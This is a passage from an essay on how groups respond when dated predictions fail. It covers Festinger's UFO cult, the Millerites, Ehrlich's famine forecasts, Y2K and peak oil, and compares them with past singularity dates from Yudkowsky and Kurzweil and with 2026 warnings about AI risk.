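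Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, disputes that the Jehovah's Witnesses' dates were failed prophecies in Festinger's sense. He argues that the Witnesses mostly changed their dates because they had revised their reading of biblical chronology, and that they use prophecy more to discern a divine plan in history than to foretell events. This describes the doctrine fairly but doesn't explain why recruiting fell after 1975. The fall suggests that many members who preached door to door had understood 1975 as a prediction.

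### How groups explain a missed date

Festinger had focused on how believers try to persuade others. In a second paper in 1972, Zygmunt described three ways they explain the failure to themselves. A group may say that it got the date wrong and set a new or vaguer one. It may blame some force inside or outside the group for interfering. Or it may maintain that the event did happen, at least in part.

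Melton, a historian of American religion, thinks nearly all groups eventually settle on the last of these, which he calls *spiritualisation*. Members decide that the predicted event did happen on the day, but invisibly, in heaven or on some other plane. The best-known group he describes is the Millerites, who numbered about 50,000. On 22 October 1844 some of them waited for Christ in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York, until midnight passed. At dawn several went home. Edson led the rest in prayer, and they set out to comfort their neighbours. On the way it came to him that Christ had been due to enter the inner room of the heavenly temple that day, not to leave the temple. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of the believers who accepted this. William Miller himself confessed his error.

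In this story the prayer and the visits came before the new doctrine. Melton calls this *reaffirmation*, the repair of the group through ritual and mutual encouragement, directed at disappointed members and not the public. It also helps explain why he thinks Festinger misunderstood these groups. A millennial group is rarely built around one prediction, and when a date fails, members fall back on their wider beliefs and their life in common. Festinger had written that Miller's movement virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, but Melton replies that several million people today belong to churches descended from it.

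After a prediction fails, setting a new date is riskier for a group than reinterpreting the prophecy spiritually. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child, and she died soon after a false pregnancy. Her follower George Turner saved the prophecy by teaching that God had taken the child directly from the womb to heaven. He then predicted that the child would return in 1820. When it didn't, he lost his credibility and a rival took over.

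Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed the existing studies and concluded that many groups do survive, though he warned against relying on Martin's case because so many of the "members" were researchers. In *Keeping Faith with Trump* (2021), he sorts groups' explanations for failed predictions into four types: a test of faith, human error, blame on others, and spiritualisation. He adds that a group is most likely to recover when its leader responds quickly and defiantly, in terms that fit the group's existing beliefs, and when members get something from belonging that they can't get elsewhere. Comparing his types with the seven explanations that Balch's team recorded among Jensen's Baha'is shows how well they cover a case observed in detail.

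| Explanation that Jensen or Chase gave | Example | Dawson's type |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened spiritually | A "spiritual stone", Jensen's own message, hit the earth in place of the comet | Spiritualisation |
| Another physical event fulfilled it | Calls from reporters as far away as Australia counted as an angel's "bowl of wrath" | Spiritualisation, loosely |
| The date was a miscalculation | A bomb at the World Trade Center came three months late, so Chase added a biblical "season" | Human error |
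| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | The leaders only interpret the Bible and can make mistakes | Human error |
| The leaders had a duty to warn | Silence would have put "the blood of the people" on their hands | None |
| God granted a reprieve | Members had more time to recruit the 144,000 who would enter God's kingdom | None |
| It was a test | Jensen later called 1980 "God's fire drill" | Test of faith |

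The two without a match are the reprieve and the duty to warn. Martin offered a reprieve in the Christmas message. Unlike all the others, the duty to warn doesn't require a claim that the prediction was right, or even likely. It justifies the warning by the harm silence would have done if the disaster had come. A forecaster of any ordinary disaster could reasonably say the same, so hearing it from a group is poor evidence of dissonance.

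### Kelly and the archive

Kelly's paper on the book, the later of the two, uses 1950s UFO magazines and Festinger's files, including a box of notes at the University of Michigan that had only recently been opened to readers. He argues that the book is wrong about what Martin's group did before and after the date, and that its authors knew it.

Kelly found that the group did a good deal to spread its message before the date, although the book says it did little. In the spring of 1954 Martin wrote down messages in which aliens told her to "spread the news". Laughead sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that none of them printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* did so in September and ran a sequel in October. The group was also planning a book of Martin's teachings. On 18 December Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

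That last note is weaker evidence than it looks, because a saucer had already failed to arrive by then. Festinger could reply that the recruiting Riecken saw was a response to that first disappointment. Kelly argues that *When Prophecy Fails* moves the line between the quiet period and the recruiting to suit its thesis. It treats the hour-plus Martin spent teaching a cemetery-plot salesman in early December as part of the quiet period, but the hour and a half she spent on an Air Force sergeant on the 18th as vigorous recruiting. The magazine articles and the messages from the spring predate both periods, and they are enough to refute the claim that the group had shown little interest in converts.

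The aftermath was less clear-cut than Kelly's summary, in which Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The group did break up, and an observer who came on Christmas Day found no leadership and no recruiting. Within months Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly rightly reads these remarks as a retreat, but Laughead's is also a clear example of what Melton calls spiritualisation. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted.

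The group broke up, but Martin continued as a prophet. She travelled to Latin America with the Laugheads to study alien messages, renamed herself Sister Thedra, and taught new followers for decades. Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prediction or the Christmas message. *When Prophecy Fails* attributes the break-up to outside pressure. Martin fled under threat of committal to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of these troubles from that of the missed date.

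The files also show how far the researchers interfered. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night of the failure, Riecken scoffed at her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and gave him a passionate speech about faith, and Riecken came back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin then brightened, and she wrote the Christmas message. A paid observer in East Lansing invented a dream of rescue from a flood and faked automatic writing. Kelly concludes that Riecken prompted the message, and nobody can now tell how Martin or the group would have behaved if everyone present had been a real believer.

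### How many groups survive

If Martin's case is worthless, the general claim that groups survive depends on the other cases. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly argues that they can't support it, mainly because of survivorship bias. A group that falls apart in a month leaves little to study, whereas the Adventists are still here, so the known cases will include too many survivors. Even among those cases, he argues, the most common outcome is that the group dies. Of five groups that Melton had presented as survivors, Kelly says, two disintegrated at once, one lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although his source said that it was already defunct.

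These corrections matter, but a high rate of collapse after missed dates doesn't show that the missed dates caused it. Small fringe groups often break up anyway. Kelly himself quotes the historian Greg Eghigian, who found that local flying-saucer clubs of the period often lasted only a few months. To settle the question, a study would have to follow, from the beginning, both groups that set a date and similar groups that didn't, and no study described here does this.

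Kelly also argues that groups fare better when they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's private revelations. The Millerites and the Witnesses fit this, and so does Martin. Jensen is a mixed case, since he claimed a personal visitation and then argued from Scripture. The Universal Link, a network of mediums that began in England and expected a cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967, fits less well. Its members had little besides private revelations, but a year later they were still writing about the great release of spiritual energy they believed had taken place. The Bible also brings other advantages, including an old body of doctrine and a large public that already half agrees, which makes Kelly's idea hard to separate from Melton's view that a group survives because it has more to believe in than the date.

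Replies to Kelly have come mostly from journalists, bloggers and forum users, and apparently not yet from peer-reviewed journals. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Ryan Whalen reported that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research, a passage that the blogger SocraticGadfly (2025) considers the central point. *When the Book About When Prophecy Fails Fails*, in Christian Scholar's Review, accepts his case. One joking response to the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* is that Festinger's own behaviour would be a fine example of his theory, because his prediction failed and he then tried to convert the world to it. Ambition would explain his conduct just as well.

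*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) offers an older and more serious defence, criticising scholars for judging Festinger on the recruiting claim alone. Dissonance theory covers more than recruiting, and its main support comes from laboratory experiments in which people act against their own attitudes and psychologists measure whether the attitudes shift. Those results don't depend on Martin's group, but losing that case deprives the theory of its most famous illustration and leaves open how well it describes whole groups. The best evidence on that question is now Balch's, because his team watched a group before, during and after a missed date without pretending to belong to it.

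### Predictions to test on other groups

The following predictions apply to any group, religious or not, that has committed itself to a specific date. A proper test requires choosing the group before its date passes, because anyone who starts with surviving groups will repeat the error Kelly describes.

- Recruiting will fall or stay level after the date. Festinger predicted a rise, and a fair test counts converts and public appeals over equal periods before and after, starting before any smaller disappointments.
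- Members who face the failure alone will leave more often than members who face it together.
- A group whose leaders offer an explanation within hours or days will lose fewer people than one whose leaders hesitate.
- The group will last longer if the date was only one part of what members believed and did together. Kelly's version is that it will last longer if the prediction rested on an authority that outsiders also accept.
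- Leaders will defend the prediction for longer than their followers do.
- Each new date will persuade fewer members than the last. They will prepare less, make more excuses in advance, and give more of their time to running the organisation.
- If the remaining members seem more convinced on average, part of the reason will be that the doubters have left, an effect that rationalists call "evaporative cooling". Only a record of what the same people believed before and after can show whether anyone's conviction grew.

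## Population, Y2K and peak oil: secular groups that expected collapse

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Thirty years later, engineers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000, a fault known as Y2K. In the 2000s a mostly online movement in the United States expected world oil production to peak and industrial society to collapse soon afterwards. All three warnings came with technical reasoning that outsiders could inspect and did not depend on revelation, so they are closer to warnings about AI risk than the prophecies of the Millerites or Jensen's Baha'is were. They also provide a secular baseline for how groups react to a missed forecast.

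### Ehrlich's famines and the Simon wager

Ehrlich argued that the population was outgrowing the planet's capacity to feed it. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026), a hostile conservative article published after his death, sets his prediction of "hundreds of millions" of famine deaths beside the writer Dominic Pino's count of under four million in the 1970s, under two million in the 1980s and under one million in the 2000s. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only two hundred million, Ehrlich was wrong by a factor of at least fifty. Food production had outpaced population growth, helped by new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice.

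Ehrlich's supporters can't easily claim that his warning prevented the famines he predicted. Famine deaths fell while the population kept growing, so birth control cannot have been the main reason for the decline.

Ehrlich also wanted governments to act on his forecast. The book called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", along with taxes on cribs and nappies and payments to men who accepted sterilisation. According to *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026), he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to support a coercive sterilisation campaign in India. Jensen's sect appealed to a duty to warn after its missed dates. That is a fair defence of warnings, which usually do little harm, but a much weaker defence of coercion, which harms people whether or not the forecast is right.

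In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether resources would become scarcer and more expensive as the population grew. Ehrlich chose an imaginary $1,000 basket of five metals, with $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay Ehrlich any increase in the basket's price by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. The price fell by about 58%, more than the "nearly half" that Townhall reports, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07.

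Unlike most forecasts of collapse, the bet had a date, a public measure and terms that both sides had accepted beforehand. But it tested a narrower claim than the one in the book. It tracked the prices of five metals, not the supply of food, and metal prices over a single decade also depend on recessions and new mines. Ehrlich's loss was good evidence against his view of resources in the 1980s but only indirect evidence about famine, which the death counts settle more directly.

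Ehrlich paid up and kept warning, for more than fifty years by Townhall's count. He died in March 2026. That November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him as a "pioneering naturalist, biologist, and public intellectual", which angered both Townhall and Demsas. The tribute suggests why his failed famine forecast did him so little professional harm. His standing among biologists came from his research on butterflies as well as from the forecast.

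There is much less evidence about Ehrlich's followers. Their campaign group, Zero Population Growth, wanted births to fall until the population stopped growing. People could join because they cared about wildlife or access to contraception, without believing that famine was coming by a particular year. Its membership numbers are therefore a poor measure of faith in Ehrlich, unless someone also asked members why they joined and why they left.

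### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Another population forecast, published in *Science* in November 1960 by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, used a formula by which the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. For that to happen, the growth rate would have to rise as the population grew, because a population growing at a constant rate never becomes infinite. PJ Media's *Dang It, We Missed 'Doomsday' Again* (2026) marked the day with jokes and wrongly explained the forecast as what would happen if people went on multiplying "at the same rate".

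In the simplest version, each person's contribution to growth is proportional to the number of people, *N*:

dN/dt = kN², which gives N = 1 / (k(t₀ − t))

Here *k* is a constant and *t₀* is the doomsday. Each doubling of *N* takes half as long as the one before, so *N* would become infinite at *t₀*. The three scientists knew that this couldn't happen. They joked that "the clever population annihilates itself" and hoped to intensify the argument over population control.

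Anyone could check the forecast every year, because it required the growth rate to keep rising. The rate began to fall around 1970, so the formula had failed more than half a century before its date. No group had organised around the forecast, so none was disappointed when the day passed, and sociologists have nothing to study. The mathematics is still relevant to AI, because Good's intelligence explosion has the same form if each generation of machines designs the next one faster by a large enough margin. Long before any predicted singularity, an observer can likewise measure whether the speed-up is continuing.

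### Y2K and the quiet night

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. Programs that calculated ages or loan interest by subtracting dates could give nonsense results or stop. Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, and companies and governments spent the late 1990s repairing or replacing systems that failed the test. Little went wrong when the date came.

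Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson* quotes a passage in which the scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson cites a finding that 36% of Americans in 1999 planned to "stock pile food and water". The finding doesn't show how many did so, and storing a few days' water is an inexpensive precaution that requires no belief in collapse. He also cites a 2006 poll in which a quarter of Americans believed that Christ would return the following year, so some of the people who prepared for Y2K may have had religious reasons.

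People still disagree about why Y2K caused so little disruption. Some credit the computer repairs with preventing serious harm. Sceptics think the danger was always small, and argue that countries that did little repair work also avoided disaster.

The quiet night of the Y2K rollover reveals little about whether the danger had been serious, because both sides would have expected it. Suppose, for illustration, that a quiet night was 95% likely if the danger was serious and the repairs were good, and 99% likely if the danger was trivial. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability that the danger was trivial at only 51%. Comparing countries matters because the two explanations predict different results for countries that spent little on repairs. But the comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a country that spent little could still receive corrected software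 from foreign suppliers who had spent a great deal, and one with fewer computers had less to lose. A fair test would compare places that relied equally on the same systems but repaired them to different degrees.

Y2K was nevertheless an easy case of this problem, because engineers could run unrepaired code on a spare machine and see what it did. The fault's existence was never in doubt, and the dispute is about its scale. Nobody can test what would have happened if governments had ignored a warning about AI. If a treaty stopped the training of the most powerful models and no catastrophe followed, its supporters and its critics could both say that events had gone as they expected.

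People who had feared Y2K could not set a new date or reinterpret the danger, as Jensen and Chase did, because the calendar fixed the date and the danger had passed once the systems turned over. They were also hardly a group that could be held together, since they were employees finishing a job and households that had stored some extra food.

### Hubbert's curve

*Peak oil* is the point at which world oil production reaches its highest rate before permanently declining. The geologist M. King Hubbert provided the method, which plots production over time as a bell-shaped curve. Richard Heinberg, one of the movement's main writers, explains the reasoning in Resilience's *Peak Oil for Gen Z* (2026), a reprint of a 2025 article. Production in a region starts slowly and rises as companies drill more wells. Because they take the easiest oil first, costs then rise and production falls. The peak usually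 comes when about half of the oil that people will ever extract is gone.

A simple equation produces this curve. Let *Q* be the oil extracted so far, *U* the total that people will ever extract and *r* a growth rate estimated from past output:

annual production = rQ(1 − Q/U)

Production is low at first because *Q* is small, and low at the end because *Q* is close to *U*. It peaks when *Q* equals half of *U*, so the date of the peak depends heavily on the estimate of *U*.

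Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, which gave his method its authority. His global forecast was less successful. EnergyWire (2013) reports that in 1974 he predicted a global peak in 1995, "if current trends continue". Ken Deffeyes, a former Princeton professor, later moved the date to 2005.

By 2013 the world had used about one trillion barrels of oil. Believers had put *U*, the total recoverable supply, at around two trillion and expected production to peak when half of it was gone, so the peak was due immediately. Many industry analysts had by then accepted a total of 3.5 or 4 trillion. At the 2013 consumption rate of 90 million barrels a day, or about 33 billion a year, the world would take another 23 to 30 years to use half of that larger total and reach the peak.

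*U* changed because it depends on oil prices and extraction technology as well as geology. When prices rose in the 2000s, companies began fracturing shale and drilling horizontally through it, and American output grew from 5.1 million barrels a day in 2007 to 6.2 million in 2012. It has since passed its 1970 peak. Jason Bordoff of Columbia University told EnergyWire that worries about the peak had coincided with the high prices that paid for the new methods. In *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (Resilience, 2016), the blogger John Michael Greer, a long-standing member of the movement, similarly argues that most believers assumed geology would determine how fast oil came out of the ground and overlooked how buyers and producers would react to the price.

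Resilience's *Apocalypse always*, an essay defending the movement, argues that outsiders could not easily have checked *U* earlier because state companies control much of the world's oil and need not submit to an audit. The oil is also underground, whereas no government can hide the atmosphere from climate scientists. This is a fair explanation of the uncertainty, but it supports a wide range of dates rather than the confident early ones.

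### Who believed in peak oil

Schneider-Mayerson studied the peak oil movement through two surveys, of about 1,000 and 600 people, and three years of fieldwork. In *National Decline as the End of the World* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2013) he estimates that over 200,000 Americans adopted its ideology between 2005 and 2010. *Peak Oil*, a profile by his employer, Yale-NUS College, gives "over 100,000", so the figure is a rough guess. The believers he found were overwhelmingly white, male and liberal, and they expected scarce oil to bring down industrial society soon.

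Many respondents had acted on their beliefs. *Peak Oil* (Resilience, 2017), Frank Kaminski's review of Schneider-Mayerson's book, reports that nearly 75% had stockpiled goods, 53% had cut their driving and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11% had done nothing. Festinger thought that acts like these, which demand sacrifice and are hard to reverse, would bind people to a prediction. However, the respondents came through two blogs, one by James Howard Kunstler, who wrote a bestseller about collapse, and the other by Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who counselled people distressed about peak oil. Their readers were probably more committed than the average believer, and perhaps more frightened.

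According to Bello (2021), in *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil*, more than half of the peak oil believers surveyed had never met another believer in person. Twenty-six had left a spouse or partner because of their convictions, and half of those had never met another believer. The abstract of the 2013 paper describes "many" drastic changes, including leaving partners, but 26 people is a small share of the respondents in surveys this large.

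Schneider-Mayerson blames the internet and a "libertarian shift" in American culture for the movement's habit of preparing alone instead of campaigning. He also blames disaster films, which he connects with fatalism and with hopes of a better world after the collapse. Kaminski reports that 78% of respondents had seen *Independence Day*, but it was one of the most popular films of its decade, so the figure means little without the share of other Americans of the same age who had seen it. Kaminski, who sympathises with the believers, thinks they avoided politics because they considered it futile.

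A reviewer on Energy Skeptic, a member of the peak oil movement since 2000, objects that Schneider-Mayerson wrote about believers as if they were in a cult. The reviewer points to an oil caucus in Congress and to task forces in Portland, Oakland and other cities, but admits that most people who came to the Oakland meetings never returned because the subject was "too depressing". Both accounts may be right about different people, since blog readers and city task forces are different groups.

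### After shale oil

The leaders reacted to the new oil in several ways. In 2013 EnergyWire tried for weeks to reach six founding figures, including Deffeyes and the geologist Colin Campbell, and none replied, though silence towards one reporter is weak evidence. Others did answer. Ron Swenson, who ran a peak oil website, cited Hubbert's phrase about current trends, called the rise in production "a little blip" of two or three years, and accused sceptical universities of taking money from energy companies. Art Berman, who directed the American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas, said the theory had meant only that *cheap* oil was running out. The geoscientist Jeffrey Brown excluded natural gas liquids and biofuels, and found that output of the remaining crude and condensate had risen by only 0.3% a year between 2005 and 2012. By that measure, he said, the believers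 had so far been right.

Brown's reply is the most serious of these because he gave numbers that others could check later. By 2025 Heinberg himself put world crude consumption at over 83 million barrels a day, compared with Brown's figure of 75.5 million for 2012. If both men counted the same liquids, even the narrower series kept growing.

Heinberg conceded more than most. In Resilience's *Oil, war and the fate of industrial societies* (2026), which reprints a 2022 article, he wrote that "the most pessimistic predictions for the timing of the peak were wrong". But he still argued that conventional oil production had stopped growing between 2005 and 2010, and that shale had only postponed the decline. Religious groups reason similarly when they admit an error about the date but preserve the prophecy. Heinberg's larger claim could also be true, since a finite resource must peak eventually,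 and believers' mistake about 2005 doesn't refute that.

By 2016, according to Greer, the movement was "for all practical purposes dead". The American branch of the Association had stopped holding its conferences in Washington. The Oil Drum, one of the two most influential websites, had closed, and the Post Carbon Institute had turned the other, Energy Bulletin, into Resilience, with a broader environmental theme. Greer doesn't think the failed predictions alone killed the movement. He blames a side effect of those predictions. Members expected events to prove them right, so they made no plans to persuade anyone who remained unconvinced. The Association even opened a lobbying office before securing the money to keep it running. Greer had criticised the movement's assumptions since 2007, so his account partly vindicates him, but the closures are easy to verify.

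Individual belief lasted better than the organisations did. In a later questionnaire, Bello reports, only 10% of respondents had questioned their belief after the rise of shale oil, while most of the others had shifted their fears to climate change. People who had lost interest were the least likely to answer, so the true share of doubters was probably higher.

This doesn't fit the pattern in religious groups, where members who face a failed prediction alone leave more often. Most of these believers were alone throughout, yet few reported losing faith, probably because the prediction had not failed on any single day. The price of petrol fell, a website closed, and each reader could decide privately that the peak was late. Leaving also changed little for people whose membership had consisted of reading. In Jensen's sect, by contrast, the organisation outlasted its belief in the dates.

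### Shrinking, reinterpreting and moving on

| | Population | Y2K | Peak oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mass famine | Widespread computer failure | Falling oil output, then collapse |
| Date | The 1970s | 1 January 2000 | 1995, 2005 and others |
| Membership trend | Unclear, since people joined the campaign for several reasons | No lasting group to count | Grew from about 2004 and faded after 2011 |
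| Leaders' response | Ehrlich paid his bet and kept warning | Defenders credited the repairs | Silence, later dates or narrower definitions |
| Members' response | Unknown | The reason to prepare disappeared | About 10% reported doubts, and most others turned to climate |

Only the Y2K alarm in the table ended cleanly, and it had an unmovable date and a fault that engineers could fix. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that secular groups simply accept the evidence and disband. The peak oil movement showed all three responses that researchers look for, but at different levels: its organisations shrank, its leaders reinterpreted the forecast, and its believers moved to a new cause. A researcher who looked at only one level would have reached a different conclusion.

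The move from peak oil to climate was short, since both worries concern fossil fuels and the limits of the planet. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* (September 2026) suggests more broadly that doom is a mood that attaches itself "to different objects in turn". If so, people worried about climate should be turning up among those worried about AI. Schliesser's *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026) instead describes two "almost completely distinct groups" that hardly interact. This is an observer's impression, not a survey, but it counts against a general appetite for doom that moves between subjects. The peak oil figures are better evidence of movement between related causes than of such an appetite. A survey that asked members of AI groups what they had feared ten years earlier would test both ideas.

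### The comparison with AI in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, commentators were comparing his warning with older ones. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) quoted him alongside Ehrlich and cited President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Strom (2026) made the comparison in his headline, *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, and Smith (2026) did the same two months later in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. The political scientist John Mueller went back further in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), quoting politicians and scholars who were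 certain that the next war would destroy civilisation, including Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 thought a nuclear war was on its way.

They all argue that such alarms have a poor record, so the latest deserves little trust. The record is relevant, particularly when judging experts' confidence. But the commentators chose failed alarms for their lists, which is the reverse of the survivorship bias that Kelly found in studies of failed prophecy. A fair count would start with all the serious warnings of some past year and include those that came true. Early climate scientists, for example, predicted the rise in temperature fairly accurately, as a *New York Times* essay acknowledges in the version published by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Any list of past predictions of human extinction will also contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. And Y2K was a false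 alarm only if the repairs were unnecessary, which is disputed.

The same essay offers a better example of prevention than Y2K. Covid's exponential growth ended early because governments and households acted, though people remember the growth as exponential. When mass vaccination began in December 2020, only about a third of Americans had caught the virus. Observers could watch infections respond to the measures, which is more informative than one uneventful night. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a measured fall in dangerous behaviour after a particular safeguard was introduced, rather than the continued absence of a catastrophe.

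The population and peak oil forecasts share a different weakness, in that new technology made them wrong. Ehrlich underestimated how much food farmers could grow, and the peak oil theorists underestimated how much oil drillers could reach. This lesson is harder to apply to AI, because there the new technology is what people fear. An unexpected invention could make AI systems easier to control or make them powerful sooner, so the possibility of technical surprises is a reason for wider error bars in both directions.

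In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the statistician Ben Recht connects AI forecasts, through their use of models, with *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which backed similar fears with charts from a computer simulation. He thinks such charts create an "illusory objectivity". They can, but explicit numbers also make a forecast easier to refute. Critics could attack the oil forecasts by disputing *U*, and the 1960 doomsday forecast failed as soon as the population growth rate turned down. Vaguer warnings of social decay have survived for centuries partly because they make no measurable predictions.

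Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, tells the Los Angeles Times in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that forecasts of human extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies", because every one involves "critical untestable assumptions" about how events lead to that outcome. The peak oil movement had a similar gap in its argument. Hubbert's equation gave a date for peak output but did not imply that society would then collapse. Greer recalls that optimists and pessimists agreed about the peak but disagreed about whether it would force a switch to other energy or bring ruin. AI forecasters can likewise measure how fast systems improve, but the claim that a very capable system would lead to everyone's death needs separate evidence.

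## AI and singularity dates that have already passed

By the 1990s, people who expected a singularity were predicting the year it would happen, and several of those years have passed. The best-documented forecasts come from Yudkowsky, who gave dates for nanotechnology and for his own team's AI, and Kurzweil, who published more than a hundred predictions for 2009 alone. Both put their forecasts in writing, so anyone can check the wording as well as the dates.

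### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *nanotechnology*, in which machines would build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky gave Drexler's rough date for such machines as 2013 and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to turn the technology into weapons that could destroy the planet, and he wanted superhuman AI to arrive first. A critical post on the EA Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes the passage and describes this fear as a large part of the reason the Singularity Institute was founded.

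*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that programmers build a *seed AI* before nanotechnology arrived. The AI would at first be less intelligent than people but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky's target date was 2010, preferably 2005. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology. He based such deadlines on estimates of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others interfered. His estimate for AI was 2020. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

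In 2001 he turned the AI deadline into a forecast, writing that the institute's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He called this "only a guess" and said the timing depended heavily on funding.

In January of that year Jim Fehlinger, a reader on the Extropians' mailing list, pointed out that the date kept getting closer. He remembered 2035, then 2025, and now it was 2008, before he had paid off his mortgage. (His memory may have been imperfect. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* has Yudkowsky calculating 2021 as early as 1996.) Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that the range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". He gave four reasons for the change:

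- He had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, where he had once imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain needs vast numbers of them to do in parallel what a fast chip could do in sequence.
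- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He had begun asking by when he needed to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

The fourth reason is not evidence about AI, and the second could have moved the date almost by itself. If computing speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold reduction in the computing speed needed brings a date forward by about 20 years, and a ten-thousandfold reduction by about 27. So the forecast rested largely on one estimate about the brain that nobody could check.

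2010 and 2020 both passed without Drexler's machines or a transhuman AI from the institute. The nanotechnology forecast failed, since the outcome fell outside Yudkowsky's own 95% range. The AI forecast is harder to judge because funding never matched his hopes. He thought $100,000 would be enough to start and $300,000 would support two programmers for three years, but he also warned that even a larger staff might not finish by 2010. He was also wrong about the method. As late as 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a small team with a few deep insights building the decisive AI in a basement. Progress since then has come mostly from large companies with enormous amounts of data and computing power.

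Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was barely an adult, that he labelled the AI forecast a guess, that the critical post collects only his errors, and that critics can quote him only because he wrote his forecasts down. The critic concedes that a fuller survey "would surely give a more positive impression", but thinks the early cases still matter because Yudkowsky was already deeply involved in the subject and held a belief similar to his present one, that a new technology would almost certainly bring doom.

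Yudkowsky has since defended his younger self by saying that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts. But he did so himself in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he also wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". His ranges were wrong, which is a more ordinary forecasting error that probability distributions alone do not prevent.

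In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, and whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as "the means". He also said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) reaffirmed that range in *The Technological Singularity*, and it still has a few years left.

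### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Some of Kurzweil's predictions have come true. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, and in 1999 that drones would be common in military conflicts by 2009. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and people have checked the accuracy of those descriptions several times.

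Kurzweil was the first to grade his predictions for 2009. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote a blog called Accelerating Future, listed seven that seemed to be wrong. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports the reply. Kurzweil said he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Three more were partially correct, two were about ten years off and one was wrong. Counting the "essentially correct" predictions as correct gives 102 out of 108.

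Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, judged the predictions separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned ratings, and 24 of those rated every statement.

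| Who judged | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3%, with another 3% "partially correct" |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | Not broken down |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | About a quarter | About two-thirds, most of them plainly false |

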